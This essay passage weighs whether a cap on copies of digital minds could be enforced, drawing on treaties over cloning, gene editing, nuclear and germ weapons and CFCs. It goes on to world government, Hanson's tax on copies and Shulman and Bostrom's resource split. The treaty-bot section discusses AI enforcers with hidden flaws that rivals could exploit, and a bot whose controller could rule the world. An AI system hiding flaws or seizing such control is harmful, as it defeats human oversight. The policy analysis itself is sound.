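To clone a person, a technician would remove the nucleus from an egg, replace it with one from the person's body, and implant the resulting embryo in a womb. Scottish scientists made Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. In "therapeutic" cloning, researchers make the embryo the same way but take stem cells from it instead of implanting it.

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against the cloning of babies. Every country agreed with that aim, according to *Variations and voids*, but the United States, Spain and Costa Rica wanted to ban therapeutic cloning as well. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) explains that some governments feared a narrow treaty would imply approval of therapeutic cloning, while governments that wanted to allow this research could not accept a broad one. In November 2003 a General Assembly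 committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision for two years.

On 8 March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The Assembly called on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each state can decide which cloning that covers. The United States and Germany voted in favour, and China, France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom voted against (United Nations, 2005). None of those five defended cloning babies. UNESCO considered a binding treaty from 2008 to 2011 but dropped the idea because governments still disagreed.

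Even without a treaty, there is no confirmed case of a cloned child. In 2020 the Stanford law professor Henry Greely called this "a real mystery". He points out in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that researchers had cloned human embryos by 2013 and monkeys by 2018, and that many countries had never banned human cloning. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious group, moved to the Bahamas after American regulators stopped its work in West Virginia. It later claimed to have produced 14 cloned babies but did not allow independent tests, and few people believed it.

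One explanation is that hardly anyone would gain from cloning a person. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says that nobody has really suggested a good reason to do it. Companies clone dogs, livestock and polo ponies because customers pay for them. Cloning is also inefficient. The scientists who cloned monkeys used about 80 embryos to get two live births. At that rate a human clone would take about 40 embryos, and doctors collect only 10 to 20 eggs at a time from a typical fertility patient, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Fear of prosecution and public disgust probably discourage people too.

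Copying a digital mind has none of these practical drawbacks. It works every time and needs no womb. It could also be very profitable, whereas a cloned baby earns nothing for whoever made it.

### Heritable gene editing

Children born from gene-edited embryos can pass the changes on to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* says that China had forbidden this use of gene editing only in guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws. A court therefore convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

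China then changed its civil and criminal codes to ban implanting edited embryos. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it (cited in Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui is now out of prison and continues gene-editing research without the Chinese government's support.

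The penalties came only after the twins were born. Had He wanted to keep them secret, other countries might never have found out.

The ban has probably held partly because few couples have a medical reason to edit embryos. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass a disorder to every embryo. Many more parents might pay for a taller or cleverer child, and some entrepreneurs openly want to sell such edits, although experts doubt that editing would raise intelligence.

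Several start-ups are now testing the ban on gene-edited babies. One company, Preventive, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that another, Origin Genomics, wants to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. In the United States, the ban depends on a rider of about 100 words that Congress attaches to spending bills each year. In 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium, and in October 2026 two bioethicists asked for standards backed by "credible international oversight", according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Governments have not agreed to either.

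The Broad Institute, a private body in Massachusetts, controls part of the supply of gene-editing tools. It licenses the newest ones and forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes. AI developers could similarly license a model on condition that customers cap the number of copies they run, but they would struggle to enforce the cap once anyone could download the model.

### Nuclear weapons

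In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under the Baruch Plan. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

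The Soviet Union instead proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, that each country set its own penalties for violations, and that the veto remain. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

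Talks on a cap on digital minds could fail in the same way. The United States would probably want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it gave up any of its lead in chips, and China would want the United States to give up some of that lead first. An earlier American draft would have partly solved this problem by spreading the international authority's nuclear plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the agreement collapsed. Negotiators could spread shared data centres across countries for the same reason.

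The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. All other members promised not to acquire any, and in return could get help with nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check that members do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations to bombs.

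In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the common view that the treaty kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later left and built a bomb. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. It is hard to say how much the treaty restrained countries, because many that could have built a bomb already had American protection.

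Inspectors also did not find a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty, until after the 1991 Gulf War. They had mostly visited places Iraq had declared. The agency later won wider powers, but only in countries that agreed to them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was far more effective at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons than the number of weapons. The world's stock peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. In the 1991 START treaty, after nine years of intermittent talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. They agreed to count a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, even if it could carry more than a dozen bombs. A treaty on digital minds could likewise count each chip as a fixed number of copies, whatever it was running, which would give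 an inaccurate total that both sides could check.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of germ weapons, but it created no body to carry out inspections. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it thought such weapons added little to its nuclear arsenal.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

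The cheating therefore lasted for 17 years after the treaty took effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the threat of retaliation deters cheating that stays hidden for n years only if a country values next year's benefits at least 0.5^(1/n) times as much as this year's. When cheating stays hidden for 17 years, the country must value next year's benefits at least 96% as much as this year's, and few governments are that patient.

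Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because the same equipment can grow germs for vaccines or for weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. AI companies would probably make the same complaint if inspectors wanted to see what each chip was running. But such complaints don't always prevent inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sends inspectors into commercial chemical plants and has 193 parties.

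### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It began with a cap. Rich countries had to cut their use of CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to half of 1986 levels by 1999. Later amendments turned the cap into a ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol covers.

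Countries had strong reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and later could not sell to them, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money to help them. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986, expecting to sell substitutes.

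Some people still broke the ban. Smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of the banned chemicals into the United States in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers then traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The scientists had detected the rise by sampling air far from the factories, but no comparable method would reveal how many copies of a digital mind a data centre was running.

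The MIRI agreement's rule against selling AI chips to outsiders resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Substitutes are harder to find for digital minds than they were for CFCs. If Saad is right that developers can build equally good AI without mind-like features, a treaty could phase out those features as the protocol phased out CFCs. But if that AI were a cheap substitute for digital labour, it would push down human wages just as much.

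Quotas on digital minds would also be harder to agree on. The protocol based each country's initial cap on its past use, which favoured the countries that had polluted most. Others could tolerate this because every country's quota was due to fall to zero. Under a permanent cap on copies, countries would keep their original shares indefinitely.

### Human births

No international body has capped human births. The best-known restrictions were national, such as China's one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, and India's campaign of forced sterilisation in the mid-1970s.

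At a 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, 179 governments instead affirmed that couples and individuals have a right "to decide freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when. They rejected coercion and focused on education, health care and access to contraception. The programme they adopted is not legally binding.

Governments could take this position partly because human populations grow slowly. Parents bear much of the cost of raising a child, and women now have a little over two children on average, down from about five in the 1960s, without any global cap. Neither of these would do much to slow the copying of digital minds.

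If the law treated emulations as people, they could cite the Cairo principle against a limit on copying themselves. Supporters of a limit could reply that, under the same programme, parents should consider their future children's needs and their responsibilities to the community. A company that copied emulations as its property could not claim the right.

### How digital minds compare

The table summarises the five technologies. The judgements are rough, particularly about gain, because a weapon's value depends on what a government fears.

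| Rule | Gain from breaking it | Detection | Supply that governments can control | Penalties for outsiders | Did the leading powers want it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning declaration | Small | Hard | Little | None | Yes for babies, but split over embryos | No confirmed births |
| National bans on heritable gene editing | Small, but may grow | Hard | Some of the newest tools | None | Yes | Three known children |
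| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large for some governments | Fairly easy for tests, harder for secret plants | Uranium and plutonium | Limits on nuclear trade | Yes, for other countries | Nine nuclear powers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Doubtful | Very hard | Little | None | Officially | A huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol | Moderate, falling as substitutes improved | Possible from air samples | A few large producers | Trade bans | Yes | About 99% phased out |

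Rules have worked in two different situations. Weak rules against cloning babies were enough because almost nobody had much to gain from doing it. The Montreal Protocol worked even though many people could profit from CFCs. It used trade bans and financial help, and governments could control the supply. Five cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

For digital minds, the answers depend on whether a limit targets emulations or AI agents.

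| | Ban on creating emulations | Cap on copies of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain from breaking it | None yet, but potentially enormous | Large already |
| Ease of detection | Brain-scanning projects are fairly visible now, but a finished file is easy to hide | Large data centres are visible, but the number of copies is not |
| Supply that governments can control | Specialised microscopes, scans of human brains and chips | AI chips, though better software gets more copies from each one |
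| Penalties for outsiders | None | Chip export controls exist, but for other purposes |
| Do the leading powers want it? | Neither the United States nor China has proposed it | The United States opposes global regulation, and China has not proposed a cap |

A ban on emulations would now resemble the bans on cloning and gene editing, because emulation does not work yet and few businesses depend on it. That would change if emulation became practical. The recent history of gene editing suggests that companies may start to challenge a ban before the technology is ready.

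A cap on AI agents has no close precedent. Chips are scarce, like uranium, but what runs on them is almost as hard to detect as germ weapons, and the commercial gain from AI is far larger than it ever was from CFCs. Zaidi and Dafoe give other reasons why AI is harder to control than early nuclear technology: private companies lead its development, it is useful throughout the economy, and its dangers are harder to see.

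Even if the United States and China both supported a ban, that would not be enough without penalties for outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing more advanced AI, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Outsiders would have even less catching up to do under a cap on copies, since they could run existing models.

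### Two ways to read the record

A pessimist can argue that restraint has held mainly where few people profited from breaking it. Human cloning is the clearest case, and gene editing fits the pattern so far. The Soviet germ programme suggests that even a doubtful gain can tempt a government that expects to get away with cheating. If so, a ban on emulations has its best chance now, before anyone can make money from one, and a worldwide cap on AI agents has very little chance.

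High stakes have sometimes led bitter rivals to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and later accepted limits on their own missiles. Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics already seems to be in crisis. Many of the American scientists and officials who worked on the 1946 proposals sincerely believed in international control, but by the middle of that year the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

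The arms treaties that optimists cite are limited precedents for a cap on digital minds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require either superpower to give up any bombs, and START came only after each side had far more weapons than it needed to deter the other. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious comparable point at which more AI would stop being useful, so a government might never feel that it had enough digital workers to accept a cap.

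Even willing governments would have to act quickly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a little over two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, while START took nine years to negotiate. If the number of AI agents kept doubling every eight months, as IDC's figures for 2025 and 2026 imply, it would grow about 11-fold in the time Montreal took and more than 11,000-fold in the time START took. A shortage of chips or customers would probably slow that growth well before nine years passed, but by then many more businesses would depend on the agents negotiators wanted to limit.

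## Would a world authority strong enough to impose a limit be worth having?

An authority that could hold every country to a limit on digital minds could also impose almost anything else. Bostrom, who argued that only a singleton could keep such a limit in place permanently, accepted that a singleton might be good, bad or neutral. Which it turns out to be depends largely on its form and on how it comes to power.

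### The forms a singleton could take

A democratic world republic is probably the most attractive form of world authority and one of the slowest to build. Assadi describes how governments might gradually hand power to international bodies until those bodies could use force against a state that defied them. A new ideology might also unite countries unexpectedly. In the year 600, anyone who wondered whether one state would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, so a catastrophe could speed up unification. A world republic might arrive in time to limit emulations, which are probably decades away, but almost certainly too late to stop AI agents from multiplying. If its constitution protected privacy, it could not search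 every computer.

The United States and China could form an alliance much sooner. But an alliance is a singleton only if its members cannot freely leave, and the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lets any country leave with a year's notice. Its inspectors would also miss small clusters of chips.

A world dictatorship would probably begin with conquest. Assadi imagines a country with about 15% of world output, roughly the share of China or the United States, growing to 95% in a new industrial revolution. If only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without that growth. A dictator could search computers without a warrant to enforce a limit, but one who had conquered the world with copied digital workers would have little reason to limit their number.

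Bostrom's list also includes a friendly superintelligent machine, so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. This form of authority could arise fastest, because one developer's lead in AI might be enough to create it. It might also be the best at finding hidden copies of digital minds. Under such a machine, the world would depend on the goals that one developer had given it.

Finally, a moral code could be self-enforcing. If people who followed it favoured one another, others would gain by joining, and it might spread to everyone. Followers might refuse to hire unlicensed copies or to sell chips to their owners. But they would have to know who was cheating, and a client often cannot tell who or what drafted a contract.

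Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will form eventually, because human societies have grown from bands to nations and alliances. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even if Bostrom is right, a singleton may form far too late to impose a limit on AI agents.

### Could it find hidden copies?

Hanson doubted in 1994 that even a world government would catch everyone who copied minds in secret, since cryptography could hide them. How much this matters depends on how fast the hidden population grows. If it would multiply by g each year when left alone, and the authority finds and shuts down a fraction d of it, the population multiplies by

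g × (1 − d).

If the number of hidden copies would otherwise multiply by g each year, it stops growing only if the authority finds at least a fraction 1 − 1/g of them each year. That is half if the copies would otherwise double, and 90% if they would otherwise grow tenfold.

Hidden copies need chips, electricity and paying clients, so a competent world authority could probably keep their numbers too low to affect wages much. It would have more trouble preventing cruelty. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of copies might be tortured into slavery "in various hidden corners".

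A limit could even make this crime more profitable. In the earlier example, unlimited copying pushes a contract lawyer's pay down to $5,000 a year, and a copy costs $4,000 a year to run, so an owner who runs a stolen copy without paying it makes $1,000 a year. If a limit kept pay at $50,000, the owner would make $46,000.

### Treaty bots

Governments that distrust each other might hand enforcement to AI. Bostrom and Shulman call AI systems built to enforce agreements, perhaps permanently, "treaty bots". An ordinary treaty relies on governments to decide whether someone has broken it and to respond, and they may fail to do either. A treaty bot could detect violations and respond to them itself, and its makers could install identical copies wherever the treaty applied.

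Treaty bots could also apply rules that depend on judgement. Companies can get around a legal definition of a digital mind by removing the features it lists. Two governments might instead tell a bot to stop anyone from running more than a million minds that could probably suffer, and let it assess each case. Bostrom and Shulman think many such jobs would require at least human-level intelligence.

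Rivals could build one in either of the ways described for a digital inspector. If they built it together, one side might hide a flaw in it, as the winner of the nuclear-inspection programming contest did. If the less skilled side designed it and the more skilled side inspected it, the design might not be good enough, and the inspectors might notice an accidental flaw, keep quiet and exploit it later.

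Both methods require people to understand the finished machine. Assadi doubts this will be possible if advanced AI resembles today's systems, whose inner workings may be little more transparent than those of a human brain. Mathematical proofs about the software would help only partly, because the two sides could prove a program correct and still misunderstand what it was supposed to do.

The bot would also need a way to make states obey. If it can only report violations, governments still have to enforce the limit, but if it can shut down chips or direct weapons, whoever gains control of it could rule the world. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several groups in society to jointly supervise any autonomous military force.

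Even a perfect bot could enforce only what governments had agreed to. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with keeping agreements than with reaching them. AI might correct a government's poor reasoning, but the government could still refuse to sign unless it got a larger quota.

### Tyranny with no way out

Bryan Caplan, who disputed Hanson's growth forecasts, has also written about the danger of a totalitarian world government. On Econlib (2005), he observed that the worst totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, life in China became more normal after Mao died, and Nazi Germany lost a war in its thirteenth year. Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

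A singleton run by digital minds would have no foreign enemy to defeat it, and an emulated dictator with backups might never die. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies of committed minds could enforce tyranny as reliably as they could protect minority rights. A despot served by such copies would have less need to please anyone else.

Rival states also limit bad government in peacetime. Bostrom notes that they can overtake a stagnant country, take in its emigrants, pass on their inventions and give its reformers a model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an essay with a similar objection to world government, that people could not escape bad rulers by moving abroad. In a chapter that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that a global state could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

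The risk of a permanent world authority becoming tyrannical might be small in any one year, but it accumulates. If the chance were 1% a year and the tyranny could not be reversed, the chance of falling into it within a century would be 63%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 10%.

Caplan did not think people should panic. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism. But a strict limit on digital minds would require officials to search private computers, which those campaigns do not. Once many citizens are software, searching a computer could expose their thoughts. The encryption that lets a criminal hide copies could also protect a dissident, so an authority that could find every copy would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands.

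### A mistake that nobody can correct

A well-meaning authority could also choose the wrong rule. It might ban a kind of mind that would have lived happily, or permit a kind that suffers, because researchers had misunderstood consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove people's will to reverse them. A treaty bot built to resist every amendment would make such a mistake harder to correct. If its makers let governments amend the treaty, rivals could try to change it through threats and deception.

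Hanson's later writing on world government concentrates on such failures. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that a world government could preserve itself more easily than a national one, even if it did harm, because nothing outside would threaten it. He also expects it to overreach and promise more than it could deliver. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the same blog, he suggests that global governance may make the world system more likely to decay, as some systems do with age.

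Hanson thinks that a world government built on today's institutions would probably be too incompetent to last long, and he worries more about a competent one. He invented futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose goals and betting markets help choose the policies to reach them. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself while keeping residents content. It might suppress every rival while humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction". Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues more generally that weak government leaves room for competition, which weeds out some harmful practices, whereas strong government can pursue a mistaken goal much further.

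### Could the authority be minimal?

Bostrom thought a singleton could take forms other than a vast, rigid bureaucracy. It might, for example, be a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and that people hardly noticed in daily life. A good singleton might also preserve different societies within it, so that people could still compare them and learn from their mistakes.

This is a good reply to the worry about interference but a weaker one to the worry about tyranny. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy. Even if it starts with a single rule, only its own design can stop it from adding more.

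Whether such an authority would be worth having also depends on the rule it enforces. An authority that controlled only chip factories would be fairly unintrusive, but it could cap only the world's computing power. To limit the number of minds, it would have to know what every computer was running, so a minimal authority would be poorly suited to enforcing a cap on copies. Assadi suggests that coordination among states may be a more promising goal than world government.

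### Accepting copies and sharing the gains

Hanson's alternative is to let people copy themselves and use the extra wealth to compensate those who lose. Copying lowers wages but raises the total value of everything people own, including land, shares and the copies' own earning power, so compensation could in principle leave almost everyone better off.

Whether a particular person gains depends on what they own besides their ability to work. Suppose wages fall to a twentieth of their old level, as in the example of the contract lawyers. Someone whose future wages make up 70% of their wealth breaks even if the other 30% grows to 3.2 times its old value. If future wages are 95% of their wealth, the rest must grow 19-fold. In Hanson's growth model, where output doubles every 18 months, investments that kept pace with the economy would grow that much in about two and a half years in the first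 case and more than six in the second. Someone with no investments would lose 95% of their wealth.

Hanson therefore wants people to be able to sell part of their future wages in advance and invest the money widely, including in firms that lend to emulations. The emulations' loan repayments would then reach the people whose jobs they had taken. But people would have to sell early, because buyers would pay much less once they expected wages to collapse. Hanson recognised that people might choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians fix the problem.

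For that situation, he preferred a tax on copies to a ban. Suppose copies replace 1,000 human lawyers who earned $100,000 each, and the government divides the tax equally among those 1,000 people. As before, a copy needs $5,000 a year after tax, and N is the number of lawyers at work.

| Yearly tax per copy | Copies, if pay varies as 1/N | Payment to each displaced lawyer | Copies, if pay varies as 1/√N | Payment to each displaced lawyer |
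|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | None | 400,000 | None |
| $5,000 | 10,000 | $50,000 | 100,000 | $500,000 |
| $45,000 | 2,000 | $90,000 | 4,000 | $180,000 |

If demand for contract-law work grows strongly as the price falls, a modest tax can raise more than the lost salaries while clients pay a tenth of the old price. If clients spend the same total whatever the price, the tax cannot quite replace the salaries, though clients still gain from cheaper work. Each copy keeps $5,000 in every row, so clients bear the tax.

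Hanson acknowledged that, counted copy by copy, the policy would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations might make them feel like a separate class and provoke a revolt. Short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but the two groups live together and are often friends. He wanted emulations to be as well integrated. Governments would also have to identify who had lost out, and Hanson admitted that political systems often fail to make deals that would benefit everyone.

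Such a tax could do some good without a world authority. A country could tax domestic clients' use of copied lawyers and compensate its own workers, although it would struggle to detect copies working from abroad.

Hanson also argued that delay would make the eventual change more sudden and unequal. Computers would be cheaper by then, so the first emulations could run very fast from the start and gain years of experience before others could compete. He thought people who wanted a fairer transition should, if anything, speed up the technology. This is a strong objection to a limit that is likely to collapse, but it has little force against one that a singleton could maintain forever.

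### The lives a limit would prevent

A successful limit might prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Bostrom explain that, on many views that value creating such lives, a future without them would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and permanent loss of the future's potential.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives reasons to think that digital lives could be better than ours. During human evolution, a few moments in a fire could prevent someone from having any more children, while no single meal could bring a comparable benefit. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers of digital minds need not copy this imbalance, or the boredom that makes pleasures fade. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a mind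 that never tired of one pleasure might get stuck repeating it.

Many people do not think that preventing a happy life wrongs anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. A convincing reply in the forum post is that someone can care about the welfare of whoever will exist and still see no value in adding more people.

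Some philosophers accept a duty to prevent miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. Their view supports strict rules on how digital minds live, and it supports a cap on their numbers only if those rules would fail. Others think happy lives can offset miserable ones, so a world that already contained much digital suffering might need more happy minds.

Existing digital minds could also object to a limit. Some might want copies as much as people want children, and Hanson argued that an emulation who chose many poorer copies over one rich self would not be worse off by her own standards. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips and however they came to exist. If so, a government that let humans reproduce freely but forbade emulations from copying themselves would need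 a good reason for treating them differently.

The speed of copying could be such a reason. Shulman and Bostrom test a rule by asking whether people would accept it for humans who could reproduce just as fast. Bostrom and Shulman compare such restrictions to campaign-finance laws, which limit how much billionaires can spend on political speech. This reasoning would justify a limit on the rate of copying more easily than a total ban.

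### Giving humans a ten-thousandth

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise between people who care mainly about humans and people who want as much welfare as possible. They compare three ways to divide the resources of a very rich future between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries |
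|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

To someone who wants to maximise total welfare, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human perspective it might be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. Both sides could therefore accept C instead of gambling on getting everything or nothing.

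The figure of 90% is much less secure than the figure of 99.99%. The forum post complains that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain it, and the answer depends on how quickly people stop benefiting from more wealth. Let x be each person's wealth under policy A, as a multiple of the level at which life is just worth living. If welfare is log x, then C is 90% as good as A only when

log(x/10,000) = 0.9 log x, so x = 10^40.

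That is an absurd amount of wealth. If welfare instead levels off, for example as 1 − 1/x, x need only be about 100,000. Each person would have ten times the minimum under C, and more wealth could add little to their welfare. The compromise is attractive if human needs are limited in this way, and they may well be. A larger human share would make it safer, and Bostrom and Shulman elsewhere say a case could be made for giving existing humanity 10%.

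Policy C does not require a cap on the number of digital minds. An authority would mainly have to protect humans' property, which might be easier than counting copies. But it would have to be very strong, because humans would hold a ten-thousandth of the resources and be vastly outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom think the bargain would be harder to keep than to describe.

One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and to design later generations the same way. They see a moral problem in engineering minds to consent, though they note that programmers have to give a mind some preferences. Copying could also end this majority. If one mind in a million rejected the bargain and its copies doubled every month while the number of other minds stayed constant, the dissenters would be as numerous as the rest in 20 months. The authority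 might therefore still have to restrict copying.

The authority would also have to govern space, where Bostrom and Shulman say most of the solar system's resources lie. A society that reached those resources first could outgrow the others and then easily coerce them. Even a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition if independent space colonies are within reach. Such a government could not guarantee humans their 0.01% for long.
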